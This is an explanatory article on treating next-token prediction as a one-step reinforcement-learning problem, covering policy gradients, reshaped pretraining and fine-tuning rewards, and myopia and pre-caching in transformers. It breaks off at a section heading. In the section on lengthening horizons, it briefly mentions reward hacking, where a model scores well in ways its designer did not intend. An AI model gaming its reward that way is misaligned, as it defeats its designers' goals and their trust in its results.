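# Next-token prediction as a contextual bandit, and the move to multi-step objectives with intermediate feedback

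## Background on token prediction and learning from reward

A language model is a program, nowadays a large neural network, that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or chunks of words, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It generates text one token at a time by sampling a token from these probabilities, appending it, and computing the probabilities again. In *Lecture 1*, Lambert calls this process by its standard name, autoregressive generation.

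Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token in existing texts. Each prediction is scored immediately and doesn't change the text that follows. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its own choices, such a prediction is a one-step episode, meaning that it ends after a single action and there are no later consequences to learn from. Researchers have tried several ways to extend the episode so that the choice of a token is rewarded or penalized for what follows it.

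### Predicting the next token

One small example can carry most of the terms. Take the sentence "Ice melts when heated", count each word as a token, and start a model off with "Ice". Suppose the model gives "melts" a probability of 0.6 and "forms" 0.4, and then always writes "when". After "Ice melts when" it gives "heated" 0.8 and "cooled" 0.2. After "Ice forms when" it gives each of those two words 0.5. (These are made-up numbers, and a real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens.)

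Training on this sentence uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to lower the average loss over a very large body of text. The loss for "When" is zero, because the model gave it a probability of 1. The loss for "heated" is about 0.22, and the loss for "melts" is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The three losses add up to about 0.73, which is −ln 0.48, and 0.48 is the probability that the model would complete the sentence in exactly this way. This is because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) starts from this identity.

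When the training software computes the loss for "heated", it feeds the model the true preceding words, "Ice melts when". If the model were generating the text itself, it would write "Ice forms" four times in ten, but training on this sentence never uses that continuation. This practice is called teacher forcing. It is efficient because one pass through the network gives the probability of every token in a complete text, whereas generation, as Han and Hu note, has to go token by token. It also makes training differ from use. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) argue that people often conflate teacher-forced training with autoregressive inference (inference means running a trained model), and that an argument about one need not hold for the other.

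### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

The first stage of training, pretraining, is next-token prediction on a huge, unsorted body of text. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) classes it as behavioural cloning, a form of imitation in which a learner copies recorded choices without trying its own. Supervised fine-tuning then keeps the same loss and changes only the data, from general text to instructions paired with suitable responses. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model generates responses itself, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

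Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the training recipe has grown considerably since the first chatbots. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples. It then trained a reward model, a separate network that learns from human comparisons to score responses, and used the scores for reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples and ended with a short stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of reinforcement learning the central stage for its reasoning model R1, then returned to supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples and finished with more reinforcement learning.

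By 2026 several developers had also begun training specialist models, for mathematics or coding for instance, and then merging their skills into a single model by having the specialists grade text that this model writes. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about the method. Developers have kept the same broad order, training models on prediction first and on reward afterwards. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, in *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, credit that order with most of the recent progress on reasoning tasks.

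### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning usually describes its tasks as Markov decision processes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines these as processes in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

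In text generation, the action is the next token, the policy is the language model, and the state is the prompt plus every token generated so far. Once a token is chosen, the next state is fixed, because the software just appends that token. Chan and colleagues stress that the last token alone is not enough to serve as the state, because a state must contain everything in the history that is relevant to what comes next. In the example, "when" alone doesn't determine whether "heated" or "cooled" would make the sentence true.

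A checker could award 1 if the finished sentence is true and 0 if it is false. "Ice melts when heated" and "Ice forms when cooled" would earn 1, and the other two combinations would earn 0. This is an outcome reward, given once for the finished response or task. If the checker also scored the half-finished sentence, that score would be a process reward, which is given for an intermediate step.

For the three choices in "melts when heated", the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The return-to-go of a choice is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, so here it is 1 for each choice. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can shrink later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the returns-to-go become 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With γ = 0, they are 0, 0 and 1, so "melts" gets no credit, although it determined which ending would be true. The horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards count when scoring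 an action, and at γ = 0 it is zero. Such an objective is myopic, meaning that it optimises the immediate step and ignores effects on later steps. The term describes the objective here, and a model trained on it may or may not behave myopically. Reinforcement learning on language models mostly uses γ = 1, which applies no discount.

The value of a state is the average return-to-go that the current policy earns from it, which is 0.8 after "Ice melts" and 0.5 after "Ice forms". After "Ice" alone, it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. The advantage of an action is the average return-to-go after taking it minus the value of the state in which the model took it. "Melts" has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.68 = +0.12, and "forms" has one of 0.5 − 0.68 = −0.18. "Forms" is an acceptable next word, but its advantage is negative because this model tends to complete "Ice forms" badly, which further training could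 change.

### The policy-gradient rule

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy-gradient methods, which share one rule. Let the model act and collect the rewards. Then make each action it took more likely if the return-to-go came out above what one would expect in that state, and less likely if it came out below, in proportion to the gap. In symbols:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\big(G_t-b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

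Here θ stands for the model's parameters and J(θ) for its average total reward. The left-hand side is the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. On the right, π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability of action a_t in state s_t, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction that makes this action more likely. G_t is the return-to-go, and b(s_t) is a baseline, an estimate of the return expected in that state. The state's value is a natural choice of baseline. Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline makes single updates less erratic and, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action taken, leaves their average direction unchanged.

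In the example, if the model writes "Ice forms when heated", the reward is 0 and the factor in front of "forms" is 0 − 0.68 = −0.68, which strongly lowers the probability of "forms". If it writes "Ice forms when cooled", the factor is 1 − 0.68 = +0.32. The two endings are equally likely, so the average factor is −0.18, which is the advantage of "forms". The rule is therefore right on average but can be far off for any single sample. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward. It gets harder when hundreds of tokens separate a choice from the reward, because each later choice adds randomness to the result.

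The 𝔼 in the formula is an average over text that the current model produced, which is called on-policy text. Text that people wrote is off-policy, and *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes teacher forcing as training on off-policy samples. The distinction is less clear in practice. Han and Hu point out that one piece of software typically generates the responses while another updates the model, and that the two can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. The copy that generates the responses may also be some updates behind. Developers correct for the mismatch with importance sampling, which weights each sample by its probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the copy that generated it.

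### From classification to multi-step decisions

Learning problems get harder as the learner receives less feedback and as its choices start to affect what happens next. Supervised classification is the easiest case. In Banking77, a dataset of messages from bank customers, the task is to sort each message into one of 77 intents, such as a declined transfer or a request to change a PIN. Whatever the learner guesses, it can see from the correct label that one intent is right and the other 76 are wrong. This is called full-information feedback because it reveals how every possible action would have scored.

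In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) turned the same collection into a contextual bandit by withholding the labels. A language model received a message, named an intent, and was told only whether its answer was correct. A wrong answer leaves 76 candidates, so the learner has to try others to find the correct one, which is called exploration. The blog post *RL on Language under Single-step Settings* defines the contextual bandit formally. In each round, a context arrives from a fixed distribution that the learner cannot influence, the learner picks an action and receives its reward, and the round ends.

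In a multi-step decision process, earlier choices affect which later choices are correct. Once the model has written "Ice forms", for example, the ending "heated" changes from correct to false. A learner in this setting has to explore, as in a bandit, and also assign credit across steps.

Next-token prediction does not exactly fit either of the first two descriptions. Each prediction ends after one action, as a bandit round does, but the text then reveals the correct token, as a label would, which makes the problem easier than a true bandit. Wu and colleagues give the comparison with bandits a mathematical basis by deriving the cross-entropy loss from the policy-gradient rule under a suitable choice of reward.

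### Two meanings of "bandit"

Papers on language models use "bandit" and "single-step" for two different things, which can make comparisons between papers misleading. In some, the single action is one token. Wu and colleagues, for example, treat generating one token as a complete episode. *OLIVIA* (2026), a method for adapting agents while they run, identifies a bandit structure in the step where a model selects its next action. The network's internal state at that step is the context, and each candidate action is scored with its own set of weights. *OLIVIA* explicitly does not claim that the whole model is a bandit.

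Others treat an entire response as the single action. Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as bandit-style because one prompt and one completion make up the whole episode. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, uses "single-step" for an update that treats the full sequence as one action. That action may be thousands of tokens long, and the reward at its end applies equally to every token. So a method can be single-step in Jang's sense and still have a long horizon measured in tokens.

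From here on, a "one-step episode" is one in which the action is a single token, and a "response-level bandit" is one in which the action is a whole response with one reward. The same response can also be described as a "token-level decision process", in which choosing each token is a separate decision.

| Name | Action | What the action changes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step episode | One token | Nothing: the next context comes from the existing text |
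| Response-level bandit | A whole response | Nothing: the next prompt comes from the dataset |
| Token-level decision process | One token | The state in which the model chooses every later token |

*RL on Language under Single-step Settings* shows that the response-level bandit and the token-level decision process are mathematically equivalent when there is a single reward at the end, though they suggest different ways of assigning credit. The bandit description no longer applies once a response affects the next prompt, as in a dialogue or when a model uses software tools over several turns.

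### The choices in lengthening a horizon

Before lengthening the horizon of next-token prediction, a designer should find out how much is missing by writing it as a reward problem, then asking what it already teaches about later tokens and on which long sequences it fails. The smallest change keeps supervised learning but has the model predict something different, for instance several coming tokens at once. A larger change trains the model on its own output instead of a human corpus. This requires a source of reward, and ordinary pretraining text is one candidate. If the reward arrives only at the end, the designer must decide how to divide it among tokens and turns, or else add process rewards along the way and find a person or system able to judge unfinished work. Finally, the designer must decide whether and how far to lengthen the horizon, because a longer one also leaves more room for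 reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward in a way its designer did not intend.

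## Writing next-token prediction as a one-step reward problem

The cross-entropy loss contains no reward term, but Wu and colleagues obtain the same update from the policy-gradient rule by choosing a reward that depends only on the current context and token. Their derivation takes three lines, and several proposals for improving next-token training amount to changing the reward in the last line.

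### Deriving the reward

Take a context s, and let x be the token that follows it in the corpus. If the episode ends after one token, the return-to-go is simply the reward for that token. Without a baseline, the policy-gradient rule reduces to

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;r(s,a)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. Cross-entropy training follows the gradient of log π(x | s), which one can rewrite in the same form:

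$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x\mid s)&=\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(x\mid s)}\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x\mid s)\\
&=\sum_{a}\frac{\mathbb{1}[a=x]}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\\
&=\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\frac{\mathbb{1}[a=x]}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the usual derivative of a logarithm. The second spreads the single term over the whole vocabulary, using an indicator that equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The third uses the derivative of a logarithm again, in reverse, to replace ∇π(a | s) with π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s). Comparing this with the policy-gradient rule gives the reward:

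$$r(s,a)=\begin{cases}1/\pi_\theta(a\mid s)&\text{if }a=x\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So the correct token earns the inverse of the probability that the model gave it, and every other token earns nothing.

This reward contains the model's own probability, which the update has to treat as a fixed number (Wu and colleagues mark it with a "stop-gradient" operator). Otherwise the two procedures are not equivalent, because the average reward is π(x | s) × 1/π(x | s) = 1 whatever the model does, and no change to the model can raise it. The derivation shows that the two procedures make the same update at every point in training, which is a weaker claim than saying that a language model maximises a reward in pretraining.

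The division by π is an importance weight, which corrects for sampling tokens from the model instead of the corpus. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, it will sample that token only one time in five, so each occurrence must count five times.

### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first is correct. The model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Cross-entropy training moves the logits in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the correct token. If p is a token's probability, the component of this direction is 1 − p for the correct token's logit and −p for each of the others, so here the direction is (0.8, −0.5, −0.3).

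Suppose the model samples a token and receives the reward above. One time in five, it samples the first token, receives a reward of 1/0.2 = 5, and makes an update of (4, −2.5, −1.5). The other four times, the reward is zero and there is no update. The average update is (0.8, −0.5, −0.3), which is exactly the cross-entropy direction.

A plain 0/1 reward, 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise, gives an average update of 0.2 × (0.8, −0.5, −0.3) = (0.16, −0.10, −0.06). This has the same direction as the cross-entropy update but is one fifth the size. The gap grows as the correct token becomes less probable. At a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy step is only 1.1 times as large as the 0/1 step, but at 0.001 it is a thousand times as large. Cross-entropy therefore concentrates learning on tokens the model didn't expect, which barely affect the update under a 0/1 reward. An untrained model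 gives nearly every token a tiny probability, so it would learn extremely slowly from a 0/1 reward.

The two wrong tokens lose probability in either case, although neither reward penalises them. Wu and colleagues point out that this happens because softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest.

### Calibration under log loss

The two rewards differ only in the size of the update when a context has one correct answer, but they train the model toward different probabilities when the context can continue in more than one way. Suppose the corpus continues a context with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and let p be the probability the model gives A.

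Under cross-entropy, also called log loss, the average loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). It is lowest, at about 0.67, when 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. It rises to 1.85 at p = 0.99 and becomes infinite if the model gives B zero probability. Under the 0/1 reward, the average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, which rises until p = 1. The average reward is 0.52 for a model at (0.6, 0.4) and 0.60 for one that always chooses A.

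The factor 1/π accounts for the difference. With it, the average reward is 0.6/p for choosing A and 0.4/(1 − p) for choosing B. If the model has drifted to p = 0.8, these are 0.75 and 2, so training moves probability back to B. At p = 0.6 both equal 1, so training leaves p unchanged on average. A token's average reward falls as the model gives it more probability, and the two rewards are equal when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

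Probabilities that match frequencies in this way are called calibrated. They describe which text is likely to come next, so if most writers repeat a mistake, a calibrated model gives the mistake a high probability. The best possible predictor is calibrated, but a real network only approximates it. Calibration helps later training because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model still produces. A model that always writes A can't learn that B would have led to a better ending. The same concern applies to methods that have a model reason before predicting a token and then give a 0/1 reward for matching the text.

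### Where the comparison with bandits fails

A next-token predictor would learn very slowly from true bandit feedback. With a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, if it assigned the correct token a probability of 0.001, it would sample that token about once in a thousand tries and learn very little from the other tries.

Pretraining avoids this problem because its feedback is full-information, so the learner doesn't need to explore. The software can compute the reward for every possible token, including those the model would almost never choose, and can therefore calculate the policy-gradient average exactly without sampling.

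"Full information" here means only that the learner is given each token's score against one particular text. If that text is "Ice melts when heated", the word "forms" scores zero in second place, even though "Ice forms" could begin a true sentence. To learn that "forms" is also acceptable, the model needs other texts in which someone wrote it.

The contexts fit the bandit description better, because the learner has no influence over them in either setting. They are not independent draws, however. Within a document, each context is the previous one plus its correct next token, and training may repeat documents.

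### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto, considers the lack of consequences a fundamental defect. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that next-token prediction is not a substantive goal, because the model's predictions don't affect the world, including which tokens come next. In his view, a goal makes some actions better than others, and a learner discovers which are better by acting and seeing what happens, whereas next-token training supplies only a record of what somebody wrote.

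Patel answered in an essay the following month. He described imitation learning as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, where the episode is one token long and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token. He accepted that what a person was likely to write is not ground truth about the world. But he thought it more useful to ask whether learning by imitation first helps a model learn from ground truth, and he thought it obviously does.

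The derivation supports the formal part of Patel's reply, since cross-entropy training does make the updates of a one-token reinforcement learner. It supports Sutton's premise equally well, because this learner's actions never change what it sees next. They still disagree about the word "goal", which no derivation can settle, and about the empirical question of what prediction contributes to later training. Patel has the stronger case on the empirical question, at least for current systems, because developers who train models to reason with reinforcement learning nearly always start from a model pretrained on prediction. Sutton could still be right that a system that learned from its own actions throughout would eventually do better.

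### Changing the reward in pretraining

If cross-entropy corresponds to one choice of reward, one can ask whether another choice would prepare a model better for reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding an exponent to the reward for the correct token:

$$r(s,x)=\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(x\mid s)}\right)^{(1-\pi_\theta(x\mid s))^{\beta}}$$

At β = 0 the exponent is 1 and the formula gives ordinary cross-entropy. A negative β raises the reward, which concentrates probability on the correct token and yields a sharper distribution. A positive β lowers the reward and leaves a flatter one. The values they used, −0.25 and 0.5, change the reward only moderately, as the formula shows when one fills in some probabilities:

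| Probability of the correct token | Cross-entropy | Sharper (β = −0.25) | Flatter (β = 0.5) | Plain 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,002 | 997 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1 |

Both settings make the model somewhat less calibrated. Suppose again that A follows a context 60% of the time, but the other 40% is now spread over a great many rare tokens. The balance point for A moves from 0.60 to about 0.63 under the sharper setting and to about 0.55 under the flatter one.

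Wu and colleagues also tried giving wrong tokens nonzero rewards. One variant gave −0.1 to wrong tokens outside the model's 100 most likely tokens, which discourages implausible continuations. The other gave +0.1 to wrong tokens among the top 100, which helps plausible alternatives keep some probability.

Wu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 1 billion parameters up to 20B-A1B, which has 20 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. They pretrained every model on 500 billion tokens. The 4B, 10B-A0.5B and 20B-A1B models then went through "mid-training" on another 100 billion tokens with more reasoning material, followed by 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They kept synthetic long-reasoning examples out of all the training data, so that any lengthy reasoning would have to develop during reinforcement learning.

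The differences were small before reinforcement learning. At the end of pretraining, the 1B model averaged 31.41 over 19 benchmarks with the sharper setting and 31.55 with cross-entropy. The four larger models scored 0.5 to 0.8 points higher with the sharper setting. All the settings reached similar perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, so the changed rewards did not noticeably harm prediction.

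After reinforcement learning, the average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks, with 128 responses sampled for each problem, were as follows:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Sharper | Flatter | Penalty on unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 20.49 | 21.34 | 21.37 | 21.25 |
| 10B-A0.5B | 14.37 | 16.18 | 14.49 | 16.50 |
| 20B-A1B | 34.79 | 36.06 | 32.41 | 36.02 |

The sharper setting beat cross-entropy at all three sizes, by 0.9 to 1.8 points. It also clearly beat the flatter setting at the two larger sizes, but only matched it at 4B. Wu and colleagues conclude that precision helps later reinforcement learning more than diversity does. This is surprising because a flatter distribution seems to leave more room for exploration. They observed that models pretrained with the flatter setting quickly lost variety once reinforcement learning began, and that their responses became much shorter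 at the same time.

The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but not strong. Wu and colleagues report one training run per setting, so it is hard to tell how much of a one-point gap is chance. The advantage also depends on the measure. When the answer to each problem is chosen by majority vote over the model's 128 responses, the 20B-A1B model scores 43.06 with the sharper setting and 43.73 with cross-entropy. With the penalty on unlikely tokens it scores 45.48, although at 4B the penalty falls slightly behind cross-entropy. A developer could reasonably try other one-step rewards based on these results, expecting a gain of a point or two.

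### Changing the reward in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it has the same implicit reward. But in fine-tuning, the model already predicts text well, the dataset is small, and the responses often come from another writer or another model. Cross-entropy gives a very large weight to tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, whether they are essential to a solution or just reflect someone else's style.

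Yongliang Wu and colleagues proposed dynamic fine-tuning in August 2025, in *On the Generalization of SFT*, to remove that weight. Ming, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *One-Token Rollout*, give its loss for one token as

$$-\,\mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(x\mid s)\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(x\mid s)$$

where sg is the stop-gradient operator. The method multiplies the usual loss by the model's own probability for the correct token, which cancels the 1/π in the reward. What is left is the plain 0/1 reward of the worked example, computed exactly and without sampling. It therefore has the drawback of that reward too: with A at 60% and B at 40%, it favours always choosing A. This costs less in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because the usual aim is one good answer and not a faithful model of how often people write each alternative.

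*RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, reports large gains from dynamic fine-tuning. The group trained several models on 10,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged their scores on six benchmarks. Switching from ordinary to dynamic fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 13.48 to 24.19 and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 19.38 to 32.06. It raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B, which could solve almost none of the problems beforehand, only from 1.46 to 2.57. One would expect this pattern from a 0/1 reward, which mostly strengthens tokens that are already likely under the model. In the group's coding experiments, the gains were between 2.5 and 7.5 points.

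Ming and colleagues' One-Token Rollout produces nearly the same update by sampling. At each position in a training solution, it gives the model the true preceding text and samples 256 candidates for the next token from a slightly flattened version of the model's distribution. A candidate gets a reward of 1 if it matches the token in the solution and −0.1 otherwise. The loss weights the log-probability of each candidate by its reward. If none of the 256 candidates is correct, the correct token contributes nothing to the update at that position.

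They fine-tuned five models on 5,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and averaged seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | One-Token Rollout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.52 | 35.76 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.61 | 41.23 | 1.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.98 | 45.61 | 8.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.65 | 48.77 | 2.12 |
| Olmo3-7B | 37.12 | 40.00 | 2.88 |

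The result for Qwen3-4B is the exception. Supervised fine-tuning left the model below the 39.14 it had scored before any fine-tuning, so much of the gap reflects a bad baseline, although this comparison is approximate because the "before" scores used different prompts. When Ming and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 examples from another dataset and different training settings, the gap for Qwen3-4B shrank to 2.4 points. One to three points is a better estimate of the method's gain. The method adds little training time, since training Qwen2.5-7B took 2 hours 7 minutes, compared with 2 hours 6 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning.

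Ming and colleagues attribute the improvement to on-policy data, meaning tokens the model sampled itself. There may be a simpler explanation. Rewards of 1 and −0.1 are the same as rewards of 1.1 and 0 with 0.1 subtracted from both, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average update. If One-Token Rollout sampled candidates from the model's unmodified distribution, its average update would therefore be 1.1 times the dynamic fine-tuning update. The match is inexact because the method flattens the distribution before sampling, so it draws unlikely tokens slightly too often and lowers their probabilities a little further.

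Their tests are consistent with this. They ran a version with no penalty for wrong tokens, which they describe as an approximation of dynamic fine-tuning. In mathematics, it averaged 45.58 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 45.61 with the penalty, and 35.31 on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 35.76. Across all the averages they compare, including coding and general reasoning, the largest difference is one point. They call the penalty crucial, but it seems more likely that most of the benefit comes from dropping the factor 1/π, which doesn't require sampling because the correct token is already known.

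### Sampling tokens without sampling prefixes

The term "on-policy" also needs care because One-Token Rollout samples tokens from the model but takes every prefix, the text before the token, from the dataset. After scoring the 256 candidates at a position, it discards them and adds the dataset's token to the prefix for the next position.

In the sentence "Ice melts when heated", the model from the earlier example would sample "forms" for the second word about 40% of the time, and each of those samples would receive a reward of −0.1. The model never continues with "when cooled", so it cannot learn that "forms" might have led to a true sentence. Its own choices never become part of the context, so it also cannot learn to recover from a poor one. That would require training on prefixes that the model wrote itself. Ming and colleagues mention rollouts of several tokens as future work.

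Cross-entropy, the reshaped rewards of Wu and colleagues, dynamic fine-tuning and One-Token Rollout therefore all have a horizon of zero. Each scores a token only by comparing it with the token in the dataset, so there is no later reward to discount. The derivation by Wu and colleagues requires the reward to depend only on the current context and the current token. A method can use policy gradients, sampled actions and negative rewards and still have a horizon of zero. To have a longer horizon, it must include in a token's score some reward that arrives after the model has continued from that token.

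## What one-step training already teaches about later tokens

A model can learn foresight from next-token training, even though that training has a horizon of zero, because the people who wrote the text had foresight. Someone who writes "She is an accountant" chooses "an" because of the word after it, so a model can't predict the article well without some idea of the profession. Similarly, predicting a strong chess player's next move takes some idea of how the game could continue.

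### Adding up the token losses

By the chain rule of probability, the losses for a text's tokens add up to the loss for the whole text, as they did for "Ice melts when heated":

$$-\log q(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here q is the model's distribution. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, combine this with a second identity, which gives the average loss over texts from the distribution p behind the corpus:

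$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-\log q(x)\big]=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the texts are, and no model can lower it. The KL divergence measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are identical. A model with the lowest possible next-token loss would therefore give every complete text its correct probability and would generate text with the same distribution as the corpus.

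Suppose the corpus continues "She is" in three ways, each two tokens long. The table compares a perfect predictor with a model that always picks the right noun for a given article but guesses the article 50:50.

| Continuation | Share of texts | Perfect predictor | Model that guesses the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| a lawyer | 50% | 0.7 × 0.71 = 50% | 0.5 × 0.71 = 36% |
| a doctor | 20% | 0.7 × 0.29 = 20% | 0.5 × 0.29 = 14% |
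| an accountant | 30% | 0.3 × 1 = 30% | 0.5 × 1 = 50% |

The perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.61 on the article and 0.42 on the noun. The total, 1.03, is the entropy of the three continuations. The other model has a loss of 0.69 on the article, and the extra 0.08 is its KL divergence from the corpus. It predicts the noun perfectly once the article is given, but it writes about accountants half the time. To correct this, it has to learn that the profession starts with a vowel 30% of the time. The loss on the article alone is enough to teach it that, because the correct probability of a token already averages over everything that could follow it.

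This argument is limited because real models make small errors, which add up across tokens just as the losses do. An excess loss of 0.01 per token becomes a KL divergence of 10 over 1,000 tokens. The argument also covers only imitation, so a calibrated predictor still reproduces the mistakes in the corpus.

### Three senses of "myopic"

Whether next-token training is myopic depends on whether "myopic" refers to how training scores a prediction, what the network computes internally, or why the model chooses its outputs.

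As a description of scoring, it is correct, because the horizon is zero.

As a description of the network's internal computation, it is generally wrong. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute a hidden state, a long list of numbers, at every position in the text. Through a mechanism called attention, each position can read the hidden states of earlier positions. The loss at a late position therefore depends partly on computation at earlier ones, and training adjusts that computation too. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by treating the parameters θ as if each position i had its own copy θᵢ. If ℓⱼ is the average loss at position j, the gradient of the total loss splits into two parts:

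$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{i<j}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The first sum improves each position's own prediction. The second rewards a position for computing something that a later position can use. After "The capital of France", for example, the next word is probably "is", which is easy to predict, so the network can use that position to look up "Paris". If its capacity is limited, it may give up some accuracy on the next token for a larger gain on a later one.

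"Myopic" is again correct as a description of how the model chooses its outputs, provided that training uses teacher forcing. Later losses then don't depend on the model's prediction, so training never rewards it for favouring a word that would make the rest of the text easier to predict. If the model were scored on its own continuations, it could lower its loss by steering toward repetitive text. Arguments that treat myopia as a safety property often rely on this sense of the word. This sense stops applying once a model trains on its own output, and becomes less clear-cut when the corpus contains text from earlier models.

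### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A hidden state can be useful to later positions for two reasons. The network may have computed something there specifically because it would help at later positions, which Wu, Morris and Levine call pre-caching. Or the network may have computed only what helps with the present token, and the result happens to be useful later as well. They call such results breadcrumbs.

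To tell the two apart, they trained transformers without the second sum in the gradient. Later positions could still read earlier hidden states, but their losses could no longer change how the network computed those states. A network trained this way can leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. The myopia gap, their term for how much worse this network predicts than a normally trained one, measures the value of pre-caching.

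They first built a task in which pre-caching should matter. The network reads a series of random numbers. At most positions it must repeat the current number x, but with probability p it must give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing sin(10x) when a number arrives doesn't help at that position, but it saves the network from computing ten sines at once later. The table gives the loss divided by p. Always answering zero would score 1.26.

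| p | Normal training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The myopic networks barely learned the sum. With normal training, the sine of the current number appeared in the hidden state after the first of the network's two layers, which is direct evidence of pre-caching. The network learned to compute this sine even at p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need it.

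On ordinary text the gap was much smaller. Wu, Morris and Levine trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a model that made its own predictions but read its earlier hidden states from the normal model, so it didn't have to prepare for later tokens. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that this preparation raised the normal model's loss on present tokens by only about 0.02. At this size, breadcrumbs explain most of what later positions gain from earlier ones.

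In the Pythia family of open models, the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. The researchers describe pre-caching as no longer negligible at that size. This comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-2 because they started from normally pretrained models and continued training for a fairly short time, so some of the gap could come from disrupting what the models had already learned. On the other hand, passages of 64 tokens leave little room for long-range preparation, and 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards. None of these models had gone through reinforcement learning, so any pre-caching came from next-token prediction.

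### Planning a rhyme

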